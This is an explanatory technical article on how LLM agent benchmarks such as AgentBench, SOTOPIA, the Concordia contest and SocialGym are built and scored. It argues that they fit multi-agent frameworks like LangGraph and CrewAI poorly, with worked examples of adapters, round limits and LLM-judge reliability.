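# Benchmarks for LLM agents and why they fit multi-agent frameworks poorly

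## The parts of an agent benchmark and of a multi-agent framework

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, such as a shell command or a reply to a customer, and receives the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. Agent benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and researchers use them to compare systems under the same conditions. Multi-agent frameworks, such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, are general-purpose software that developers use to combine several agents into one system. For example, one agent may write a plan, another may carry it out, and a third may check the result.

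The software that turns a model into an agent is called its harness (many papers say "scaffold"). It contains the prompts, the memory, the tool handling and the loop. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining a whole car under various driving conditions. In this comparison, a multi-agent framework is most of the car apart from the engine. Many agent benchmarks supply their own harness, which makes them a poor fit for testing a framework.

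### One task from reset to score

An agent benchmark has tasks, an environment, an interaction loop, seats, a scorer and logs. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early and broad test of LLMs as agents, has all of them. One part of it consists of 144 tasks at the command line of a Linux machine. To show models the format, the prompt includes a worked example of a simple task, counting the files in the directory /etc.

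Each task in this portion consists of a question in plain language, the name of a Docker image (a frozen copy of a Linux system that starts up in an isolated container), optional set-up scripts that create the users and files the task requires, and scripts that check the outcome. Before the model does anything, the benchmark software starts the container and runs any set-up scripts. This step, called the reset, gives every model the same starting point.

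The container with its shell is the environment. An environment has a state, a set of permitted actions, and rules (here, those of Linux) for how actions change the state.

The next part is the interaction loop, the code that controls who acts when, passes observations to the model and receives its actions. The instructions require the model to think first and then take exactly one of three actions: run a bash script, declare the job finished, or give an answer. In the demonstration, the first action lists the directory. The loop cuts off the output because it is too long, so the next action counts the lines. The shell returns 220, and the model gives that as its answer. By default, a model fails the task if it exceeds eight rounds.

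A seat is one participant's place in the environment, such as a character, a player or a robot body. The Linux tasks have one seat. The card game in *AgentBench* has two, but a baseline program by Liu and colleagues fills one of them, leaving one for the system being tested.

The scorer then turns the finished run into a result. Each Linux task carries a chain of checking scripts f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. If o₀ is the model's answer, every script receives that answer and the outputs of the scripts before it:

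oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

The run succeeds if and only if all the scripts exit without an error. For the question about /etc, one script might recount the files and the next might compare that count with the agent's answer. Some tasks require the agent to change the machine instead of giving an answer, and for those the scripts inspect the machine. Other benchmarks score runs by the rules of a game or use a language model as the scorer, called an LLM judge.

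Each run produces a log. *AgentBench* stores it as a conversation (u₀, a₀, …, uₖ, aₖ), where each u is an instruction or feedback from the environment and each a is the agent's reply. It also sorts runs by how they ended: normally, with a malformed reply, with an action outside the permitted range, or because the model ran out of context or rounds.

This design is older than language-model agents. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has long used a convention called the Gym interface, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe its maintained version. An operation called *reset* puts the environment in a starting state and returns a first observation. An operation called *step* takes one action a in state s, computes the next state s′, and returns a new observation together with a reward R(s, a, s′). Nothing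 except *step* moves the simulation forward, so the world stands still while the agent deliberates. (A sister library, PettingZoo, extends the convention to several agents.)

LLM benchmarks inherited the shape. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write down a general model that covers many of them. At turn i the agent draws an action Aᵢ that depends on the previous state Eᵢ₋₁ and the previous observation Oᵢ₋₁. A fixed function h updates the state, and the new observation depends on the action and the new state:

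Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ)

The state E consists of the database of the simulated world, which the agent can inspect only through tools, and the log of the whole interaction so far, which the agent can read in full. The agent's memory is therefore part of the environment's state, and there is only one such memory. A team whose members remember different things fits this formula only if one treats the team as a single agent and ignores what happens inside it.

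### How one model in one fixed harness became the habit

In 2023, when it was unclear which models could act as agents at all, Liu and colleagues tested 27 of them in eight environments: the Linux shell, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores in a text world, web shopping and web browsing. To compare the models fairly, they kept everything else constant. Each model was accessed through a web server that answered requests in a standard form, and each reply had to contain a thought and an action. The researchers knew of more sophisticated methods, such as reflecting on past failures and searching over alternative continuations, but chose plain step-by-step reasoning because they considered it the easiest, cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent. When a conversation grew beyond 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the toolkit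 kept the opening instruction and replaced the oldest exchanges after it with a notice giving the number of messages removed.

These choices were sensible for the purpose, but they all concern prompting, memory and control flow, which developers use a framework to decide.

Even the overall score is designed for comparing models. Liu and colleagues divided each model's result in each environment by the average for all 27 models, then averaged these ratios across the eight environments. GPT-4 did best with a score of 4.01, about four times the average. Format rules also had a large effect on the results. In the database tasks, 53.3 percent of runs ended because a reply broke the required format, and in the household tasks, 64.1 percent ended because the model chose an action that was not on the permitted list. Liu and colleagues attributed this mostly to poor instruction following, which is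 a fair reading when the subject is a model from 2023. For a developer testing a finished system, the same figures show how much the results can depend on the harness's conventions.

### What a multi-agent framework supplies

A formal definition comes from Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, whose experiments also found large differences between frameworks running the same model. They define a framework as

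F = ({aᵢ}, O, C, E)

Each agent aᵢ has a role, objectives, a way of planning, stored knowledge, a set of tools, and a reasoning function, which the LLM provides. O is the orchestration logic, which determines which agent runs when. C is the communication structure, and the pattern of who may send messages to whom is the system's topology. E is a shared environment with a state and rules for changing it.

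In a multi-agent framework, O does the same job as a benchmark's interaction loop, and E does the same job as the benchmark's environment. Connecting the framework to the benchmark therefore joins two pieces of software that each control who acts next, and one of them has to yield that control. C has no counterpart in a benchmark that has a place for only one agent.

How poorly a benchmark fits depends on the framework. Orogat and colleagues distinguish three types. Graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph represent the work as a directed graph, with agents or other components as nodes and the permitted paths between them as edges. In role-based frameworks such as CrewAI, the developer describes each agent's role in words, and the agents coordinate by delegating to one another. In the third type, which they call generative agent-based modeling, agents in a simulation affect one another only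 through a shared world. Their example is Google DeepMind's Concordia, where a central controller called the Game Master interprets what the agents intend to do and updates the world accordingly.

| | Graph-based (LangGraph) | Role-based (CrewAI) | Environment-mediated simulation (Concordia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | The developer's graph determines it | Usually a fixed sequence, or a manager with workers | Follows from the simulation, through the Game Master |
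| Messages | Data moves along the graph's edges | Assignments, intermediate results and reports | No direct messages between agents |
| Tools | Nodes of the graph, or functions that an agent may call | Belong to roles and tasks | The controller acts on the agents' behalf |
| Memory | Long-term retrieval plus limited short-term state | Retrieval, sometimes with records of entities and attached documents | Long-term text memory kept with the environment |
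| World state | None | None | Explicit and persistent |

The bottom row matters most here. LangGraph and CrewAI have no built-in world, so a benchmark can in principle supply the environment, and the benchmark and framework conflict only over orchestration. Concordia already includes a world, so a developer who wants to use it with a benchmark's environment must either replace the Game Master's world or rebuild the benchmark inside it.

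The types are idealizations. Orogat and colleagues say the developer sets graph-based control flow at design time. But LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents branches that select the next node based on the current data and loops that run until a condition is met, so much can still vary at run time within the graph. LangGraph also has a shared state, but this holds the application's working data and doesn't include the rules of a simulated world. LangChain describes execution as a series of "super-steps", with nodes that run in parallel sharing one super-step.

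Two protocols connect such systems to the outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an LLM application discover and call tools, and read data, on external servers. Anthropic released it in November 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). In July the project removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to keep state between calls issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An environment that runs as an MCP server would therefore need such an identifier for each run of a task.

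Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, accepts a task, reports the task's status and returns the result. One goal of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for agents to cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state", so the delegating agent learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This is convenient when the agents belong to different companies, but it makes it harder to find out why a team of agents failed.

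### Five tests of fit

Orogat and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks measure single capabilities in isolation, and that applying them uniformly across frameworks often takes substantial re-engineering. Benchmarks differ in how much re-engineering they need, and five tests can be used to compare them.

1. **A whole system built elsewhere can be the system under test.** The system under test is whatever the score describes: a model, a model with its harness, or a complete multi-agent system. A benchmark passes if a developer can enter a finished system without taking it apart.
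2. **The system keeps its own scheduling, messages and memory.** If the benchmark's loop decides which agent speaks, or trims the history, the score no longer describes the framework's way of doing these things.
3. **Each agent can have its own observations and tools.** Division of labor often rests on differences in what the agents know and may do. A reviewer without write access is a different reviewer from one who can quietly fix the files.
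4. **The task gives several agents something to gain.** The gain may come from parallel work, from information that no one agent holds, from distinct skills, or from conflicting interests. Where none of these is present, extra agents are mostly extra expense.
5. **The benchmark keeps traces and costs for each agent.** A trace is the record of a run's messages, tool calls and results.

Separate traces for each agent help locate the source of an error. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that in a tightly connected team, one invented fact or misrouted message can pass through many rounds of interaction, until the original mistake is hard to find among its consequences. Finding the responsible agent and the decisive step by hand is slow even with complete records, and without records of who wrote what, it is close to guesswork. Costs also need to be recorded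 separately for each agent, since Mohammadi and colleagues count money and delay among the basic measures of an agent's behavior, and totals for the whole team cannot show which agent incurred them.

A benchmark can pass some of these tests and fail others. *AgentBench* partly passes the one about whole systems, though Liu and colleagues probably did not have this use in mind. Their toolkit sends requests to a web server and cannot detect what runs behind it, so a developer can put an entire multi-agent system there and present it as a model.

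### A planner, a worker and a checker in a one-action loop

Suppose a developer does this with three agents in LangGraph. The task, similar to one that Liu and colleagues mention, is to make every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. The planner reads the task and writes out the steps, and the worker runs commands. The checker, whose tools can read files but not change them, inspects the result and either approves it or reports the problem to the worker. The graph runs from planner to worker to checker, with a conditional edge back to the worker after a failed check. Two of the checks, one on file ownership and one on permissions, run in parallel within a single super-step.

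The loop sends the opening instruction and waits for a reply containing exactly one action. The planner runs first, but it produces a plan rather than an action. In the Linux tasks, any reply other than a bash script, an answer or a declaration of completion ends the run, so the framework cannot send the plan by itself. It has to keep the plan inside the graph or include it in the "thought" line above the worker's first command.

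In LangGraph, the worker would normally call its shell, read the output and carry on. Here the benchmark controls the shell and returns the output only with its next request, so the graph must stop after each command. The developer therefore writes an adapter, connecting code that pauses the graph, sends the command out as though a single model had written it, and resumes the right agent when the reply arrives. LangGraph still schedules the agents, but only in separate stretches between requests.

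The toolkit cuts the conversation in each request to 3,500 tokens. If the three agents rely on this version, they lose whatever memory the framework gave them. If the graph keeps its own complete record, the system has access to parts of the conversation that were cut for the 27 models on the published list, and the comparison with them is no longer fair.

The checker is the hardest part to fit. It runs two checks in parallel, and both need the shell, but the loop takes one action at a time. The adapter can send the checks one after the other, which adds a round, or join them into one bash script and then split the combined output. The environment also doesn't support read-only agents. The worker and the checker share one shell with the same permissions, so the checker is limited to reading only as far as the adapter enforces it.

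They also share the allowance of rounds. If the worker needs two commands and the checker needs two more, they have used four rounds. If the checker then finds a mistake, the worker's one-command repair and the checker's two repeated checks bring the total to seven. Declaring the job finished takes the eighth round, and a second mistake would have put the run over the limit. A single agent that put its commands and checks in the same script would have finished with rounds left. The limit was a reasonable guard against models that repeat themselves without making progress, but it penalizes this team for checking its work.

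The final log shows alternating user and agent turns, with no sign that three agents took part. If the checker approved a directory with one file still writable, the log contains a declaration of completion and the scorer reports a failure, but nothing connects the failure to the checker. Each recorded reply may also have involved several model calls, which the success rate does not reflect. LangGraph's own records could supply the missing details, but the developer would have to save them and match them to the benchmark's turns outside the benchmark. By default, the benchmark would receive little of this information because, as LangChain notes, a developer can hide a graph's internal channels from whatever calls it.

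A much easier way to get a score is to prompt one model to plan, act and check its work in the "thought" line. This fits the loop perfectly, but it doesn't use LangGraph at all, so the score is for a single model in Liu and colleagues' harness.

The scorer could stay as it is. Its scripts check the final state of the machine or the submitted answer, so they would work just as well if the three agents had used the shell freely, in parallel, with no limit on how long they ran. A developer could remove the loop, offer the container's shell as a tool, let the graph run to its end and then call the scripts. The score would then measure the team's performance, though it would not be comparable with published results, which depend on the loop's prompts and limits.

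The task may not show any benefit from a team. Everything in it is visible from one shell, no agent holds information that the others lack, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a problem of this kind takes about eight turns. One competent agent can list the files, change the permissions and look again.

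## Benchmarks of social interaction

Social tasks look more promising for a team than the file-permissions task, because the participants know different things and often want different things. In these tasks, language models play characters who bargain, persuade each other or make plans together. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work builds on. Each of the two participants in a SOTOPIA conversation is a single agent, and one model call decides what it does on each turn. The benchmark therefore doesn't test multi-agent systems, even though it involves more than one agent.

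### How a SOTOPIA conversation works

A task consists of a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. Both know the asking price, but neither knows the other's goal. Zhou and colleagues created 90 scenarios and 40 characters, mostly by prompting GPT-4 and checking the results by hand. For each scenario they drew five pairs of characters with a suitable relationship, which gives 450 tasks.

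Each character has a profile with an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. The relationship between two characters determines how much of each other's profile they can see. Relatives, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing.

The characters take turns in a fixed order: with N characters, character i acts at step t only when t ≡ i (mod N). On its turn, a character can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing, or leave, which ends the conversation. The conversation also ends after 20 turns, ten for each character, because people could normally finish most of the tasks within that limit.

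This environment is much simpler than the Linux machine in *AgentBench*. Its state is the task plus the conversation so far, and its only rule is to add each new action to the history. If a character calls 911, the environment records the call in the transcript, and nothing else happens unless the other character reacts.

On every turn, the software gives the model the scenario, its character and the interaction so far, and prompts it for one action. Zhou and colleagues used a plain prompt similar to the instructions for human players, and left more elaborate methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step, for future work. The harness was therefore the same for every model, as in *AgentBench*.

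### Seven scores and their average

When the conversation is over, an LLM judge reads it and scores each character on seven dimensions. The judge in the original was GPT-4.

| Dimension | What the judge considers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Whether it learned something new and important | 0 to 10 |
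| Secret | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide | −10 to 0 |
| Social rules | Whether it broke norms or laws | −10 to 0 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship got better or worse | −5 to 5 |
| Financial and material benefits | What it gained or lost | −5 to 5 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven, as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up on training social agents, confirms. Its limits follow from the table:

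lowest = (0 + 0 + 0 − 10 − 10 − 5 − 5) / 7 = −30/7 ≈ −4.29

highest = (10 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 5 + 5) / 7 = 40/7 ≈ 5.71

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) instead gives the limits as −25/7 and 45/7, which would be right if either the relationship score or the financial score ran from 0 to 10. Both run from −5 to 5 in the original and in *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later extension by some of the same researchers, so the correct range is −30/7 to 40/7.

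The average combines scores that differ widely between models with scores that barely differ. GPT-4's seven scores in the original paper add up to 23.17, an average of 3.31, and believability alone contributes 9.28 of the total. The weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, averages 1.87. Almost none of the gap between the two models comes from secrets or social rules, where every model scored close to zero, the best possible score.

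### A phone sale, scored

One of the published conversations is about a new Samsung phone with an asking price of $650. The buyer, an art student named Giselle, has a target of $454, and the seller, a graphic designer named Zane, has a target of $610. Giselle objects to the full price because a private sale comes without a dealer's warranty. Zane then offers $620 and remarks that this is slightly above his target, so Giselle learns roughly what that target is. She replies that there is no way to know where the phones came from or whether they are new, and offers $400.

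Suppose the two then settle on $500 and Giselle leaves. The scores below are invented but follow the guidelines that Zhou and colleagues gave to human raters. Giselle paid $46 more than she wanted, so she gets 5 for her goal. She was convincing (9), learned a little about the phone (2), kept her target to herself (0) and broke no rules (0). Under the guidelines, merely reaching an agreement earns at most 1 for the relationship, since 5 would mean that strangers had become best friends. A free pizza is worth 1 point of material benefit, so a discount on a phone might earn 2.

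Giselle: (5 + 9 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 7 = 19/7 ≈ 2.71

Zane missed his target by $110 and gave it away as well:

Zane: (2 + 8 + 1 − 3 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 7 = 10/7 ≈ 1.43

If Giselle had bargained down to $454, her goal score might have risen from 5 to 9, but that would add only 4/7, or about 0.57, to her average. Nearly half of her total comes from sounding natural. The goal score by itself is a better measure of how well a system negotiates.

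### The partner changes the score

Zhou and colleagues had four models play every task in every pairing. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goal completion, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat 4.10. They also selected the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4, called this set SOTOPIA-hard, and brought in human players. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goal completion when playing against people, who scored 5.95. In the phone sale, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering its target price of $454, so bargaining could only raise the price.

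A strong model often did worse when paired with a weak one. In one scenario, GPT-4 and Llama-2 played two characters who had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Both failed because Llama-2 kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out.

Newer results show that a weak partner can also help. In *SocialRL* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 8.77 out of 10 for achieving its goals on SOTOPIA-hard when its partner was the small model Qwen3-8B, but only 6.95 when its partner was another copy of GPT-5.5. The reverse held on tasks from SOTOPIA-π, where GPT-5.5 achieved 57.0 percent of its goals with the small Qwen2.5-7B and 78.9 percent with a copy of itself. This is probably because the hard tasks contain more conflict, so a weak partner gives in, whereas cooperation needs a competent partner. Changing only the partner moved GPT-5.5's score by 1.82 points on the hard tasks, more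 than the 1.17-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the full set of tasks in the original SOTOPIA.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare for other reasons too. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes SOTOPIA-hard as a set of 70 tasks, although the original has 20. Its fixed-partner tests used GPT-4o as the partner and ran each task twice, so that each side spoke first once. A difference of half a point between papers means little unless they used the same partner, task set, judge and speaking order.

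### More participants and worse communication

The original benchmark has two characters who take strict turns. SOTOPIA-S4 removes both limits. Users can write their own scenarios in ordinary language, add characters, and define new measures, such as how close a job candidate came to a target salary. Conversations can have more than two participants, in a group chat or in private messages, and a message broker controls what each participant sees. The turn order can be fixed, as before, or "simultaneous", in which case each agent reads a queue of messages and decides whether and when to answer. Zhou, Su and colleagues ran up to 150 agents at once on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

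In one demonstration, five agents plan something together. Alex wants to work on a project, Taylor wants to go camping, and the other three have no firm preference. The three drift towards Alex's plan, and Taylor eventually agrees to put the project first. This is a real group process, in which a majority forms and agents lobby privately. But Zhou, Su and colleagues offer it as an illustration of what the system can simulate, and it has no standard set of tasks or ranking.

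*Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps two participants but makes it harder for them to understand each other. It adapts 180 conversations from SOTOPIA and runs each in four conditions, for 720 in all. In the first condition, communication is normal. In the other three, one character respectively speaks vaguely ("It might work you know what I mean"), follows the conventions of a different culture, such as refusing indirectly, or is too emotional to explain anything clearly. Only that character's prompt changes, so the test measures the other character's model. Xuan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the scenarios' public descriptions, because the originals could give away the private goals.

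The benchmark adds two five-point ratings, one for confusion remaining at the end and one for mutual understanding. Communication barriers reduced mutual understanding by more than 45 percent on average across four models. When the other character was vague, GPT-4o-mini's mutual understanding score fell from 4.56 to 1.76 and its goal score fell from 7.60 to 5.61. Telling the model to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase barely helped, and additional training helped only modestly. All four models were small or older, so the size of the drop may not hold for current ones. The human checks were fairly reassuring. People identified the type of barrier correctly in about 68 percent of cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at about 0.80.

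### The Concordia contest

All these benchmarks keep the harness simple and compare models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest that did the opposite. It ran in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and used Concordia, the simulation framework with a Game Master. Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the software around it. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

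π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes and f is the submitted code, which can keep a memory, do calculations or enforce rules. An agent could call the model more than once.

The scenarios were "mixed-motive", meaning the participants' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker can earn more today by going to work. The other four scenarios were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show made up of small strategic games.

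Each scenario G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩ combines a setting E, a strategy ρ for the background players, and a mode m. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent make up the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when other players are present. In visitor mode, the submitted agent is in the minority and has to work out the group's customs. These scenarios address the partner problem more directly than SOTOPIA does, because every agent meets several kinds of partner. For the final evaluation, the organizers also used scenarios the teams had not seen.

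Twenty-five teams entered agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the theoretical maximum for a scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organizers called the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Since every team used the same model, differences between the entries reflect the harness, which is what a framework developer wants to know about. The evidence is weak in other respects. Smith and colleagues note that the model sometimes produced no meaningful output and that several teams did much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, possibly because they had tailored their agents to the public ones. A stronger model might depend less on its harness or make better use of it. Entries were written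 for Concordia, so a team with an existing system in LangGraph or CrewAI would have had to rewrite it.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

SOTOPIA and Social Veil rely on a language model to judge conversations. Such judges are commonly criticized as biased, for example towards longer answers or their own text. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores that GPT-4 and human raters gave to models. The correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for financial benefits and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. When the scores differed, GPT-4's were usually higher.

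The most favorable evidence for LLM judges comes from *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games whose rules determine who wins. Qwen3.8-27B rated every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. In 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same game with different results, the player with the better result had the higher average rating 92.5 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across the ten models in the tournament, the judge's ranking and the ranking by game results had a correlation of 0.98.

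This is good evidence that the judge isn't arbitrary. However, the transcripts it rated included the results of the games, so they often showed who had won. When He and colleagues left out the goal score, agreement fell to 81.0 percent, and even that may be too high, since the judge may also rate a player as more convincing when the transcript shows that the player won. The ten models also ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. With differences that large, and with more than a thousand games per model, random errors in the ratings mostly cancel out. A correlation of 0.98 under these conditions doesn't show that the judge can separate two similar systems or score a single conversation correctly.

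Open conversation also lacks the explicit result that made the games easy to judge. When two colleagues agree on who will present to a client, both may sound pleased at the end of the transcript even if the plan can't work. He et al. acknowledge that many real interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building trust, have no clear winner.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, tested this more difficult case with HICO-Bench, a benchmark in which two agents with private information talk and then separately record the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan satisfies both agents' private conditions, and an LLM judge checks that the conversation supports the plan. For instance, Maya asks Leo for help with a presentation, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. The scenario has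 a version where she can and one where she can't, and no plan is right in both. A reply like "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind in either version, but it fails if Maya can attend.

Kang and colleagues ran thirteen models with Qwen3-8B as the partner and had an LLM judge give SOTOPIA ratings as well. These are some of the results, including recent models:

| Model | SOTOPIA goal rating (0 to 10) | Plans that passed both checks |
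|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.52 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

Twelve of the thirteen models have goal ratings between 9.12 and 9.75, but their success rates range from 50 to 82.5 percent. Of the conversations with a goal rating of at least 8, 36 percent failed the checks. GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, although Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded far more often.

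The rank correlation between goal ratings and success across the thirteen models is about 0.78, clearly lower than the 0.98 in the games, though the comparison is rough because the games figure uses the average of all seven ratings. The correlation is about 0.86 for the part that the program checks alone. The judge's ratings therefore contain information about which model is better, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular conversation achieved anything. The success rates also have a weakness, because both records have to match and a mistake by the small partner model therefore counts against the model being tested.

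### A team behind one character

Suppose a developer wants a team of three agents to play Giselle, the phone buyer. An analyst estimates the lowest price Zane would accept, a strategist chooses the next offer and writes the message, and a checker makes sure the message doesn't reveal the $454 target. This team is easier to connect than one for the Linux tasks, because the agents need nothing from the environment until they have written their message. LangGraph can therefore run the whole graph and return one line of dialogue. SOTOPIA-S4 can send its requests to a user's own model server, so a developer could again present the team as a model.

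The framework controls its own scheduling, messages and memory within a turn, but the benchmark controls what happens between turns. In the original version, the team can't interrupt, send a second message or wait for a better idea without using up a turn. The simultaneous mode of SOTOPIA-S4 relaxes these limits but makes scores harder to compare with the published ones.

The benchmark sends one prompt per character, so it cannot give the three agents different information. The developer can do this in the adapter, and it might be useful: if the agent that writes the messages never sees the figure of $454, it can't reveal it. But another developer's adapter might divide the information differently.

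The judge receives only the finished conversation. If the checker catches a message that would have revealed the target, Giselle's score for secrets might be 0 instead of −3, which would raise her average across the seven dimensions by 3/7, or about 0.43. As in the Linux tasks, the record doesn't show the checker's contribution, and a single model that never made the mistake would get the same score. Three agents acting once per turn make 30 model calls in a full conversation, compared with 10 for a single model, and none of the dimensions measures this difference.

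A developer can still use SOTOPIA to compare a single model with a team built from the same model by keeping the partner, judge and tasks the same and having each side speak first equally often. If the partner gives in to almost anyone, the single model will already do well and the team can't show an advantage. Ratings near the ceiling cause the same problem, since a model that scores 9.75 out of 10 for achieving its goals has almost no room to improve. The checks in HICO-Bench leave more room, and those run by a program don't depend on how pleasant the conversation sounds.

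Alternatively, the framework could run both sides, with Giselle and Zane as two agents in AutoGen. The framework would then control the turn order and the messages, and the judge could score the transcript as usual. The developer would have to keep each agent's goal out of any shared memory, or the negotiation would be pointless. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a lower price is good for Giselle and bad for Zane, and an average of their scores would hide both effects.

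SOTOPIA-S4 could in principle supply the scenarios and the judge while another framework runs the conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues instead present it as an alternative to AutoGen and CrewAI, noting that those two have no ready-made characters, social scenarios or automatic evaluation. Users can upload characters, start a simulation and collect the results through its published API, but the API lists no operation for an outside agent to submit its next move.

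## Benchmarks built on games

In a game, the rules determine who wins, so a benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge. Games can also hide information from players, who must then work out what the others know or which side they are on. Opponents adapt, so a strategy that beats one may lose to the next.

Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* that classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma are probably in the training data, so a good result may reflect memorization more than strategy.

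### From one game to twenty-two

The first benchmarks of this kind used one game each. AvalonBench (2023) used the board game Avalon, and Werewolf Arena (2024) used Werewolf, which also appears in MultiAgentBench, a later benchmark for multi-agent systems. In both games, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the majority has to identify them through discussion.

Collections of games followed, and He and colleagues compare them by how much group interaction they contain. TextArena (2025) has 11 games for more than two players, but players exchange messages in only five of them, and one has secret teams. MindGames (2026) has four environments, again with one hidden-role game. SocialGym, their own collection and the test of LLM judges described above, has 22 games, of which 16 are for more than two players, ten include group conversation and six have hidden roles.

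| Family | Games | What the players do | Agreement with overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 6, including Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors | Choose at the same time, mostly without talking | 0.55 |
| Economic | 4, including Bargaining and the trading game Bohnanza | Divide or trade resources | 0.04 |
| Bluffing | 4, including Coup and Sheriff of Nottingham | Make claims about hidden cards, dice or goods | 0.47 |
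| Hidden-role | 6, including Werewolves and Spyfall | Find or protect a secret team | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | 2, Survivor and Dead Last | Form alliances and vote each other out | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation. A value of 1 means the family alone ranks the ten tested models in the same order as all the competitive games together, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Four games that reward cooperation or coordination don't count towards the ratings.

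All 22 games run on one engine, which extends SOTOPIA's loop to any number of players. A game consists of phases. For each phase, a configuration file specifies who may act, which actions are legal, whether players act in turn, in random order or all at once, and who sees the messages.

In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves play against four villagers. At night the werewolves vote on a victim, and only they see these votes. One villager, the Seer, can inspect a player, and the engine sends the result only to the Seer. During the day everyone talks in public and votes to eliminate someone. The village wins when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the surviving villagers.

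On a player's turn, the engine sends the model the rules, the player's goal, any secret, the messages visible to that player and the legal actions. The model must reply with one action in a fixed format. If the engine can't read the reply, the player does nothing that turn.

### How results become ratings

He and colleagues ran ten models through 4,588 episodes (complete games), which took about 156,000 model calls. Since a model's result depends on its opponents, every model played every other in a round-robin. In games where everyone plays alone, each seat went to a different model. In team games, one model filled all the seats on a side, and the models in each pair played both sides equally often.

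The rules give every player a score. For each pair of opposing players, the one with the higher score has won, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A Bradley–Terry model then converts these results into ratings. It assumes that every model i has a strength sᵢ and that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Writing the strength as sᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400) turns this into the Elo formula known from chess, where R is the rating:

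P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

GPT-5-mini came first overall with a rating of 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B came last with 922. The gap is exactly 200 points, so the formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.316) ≈ 0.76

The best model should therefore outscore the worst about three times in four.

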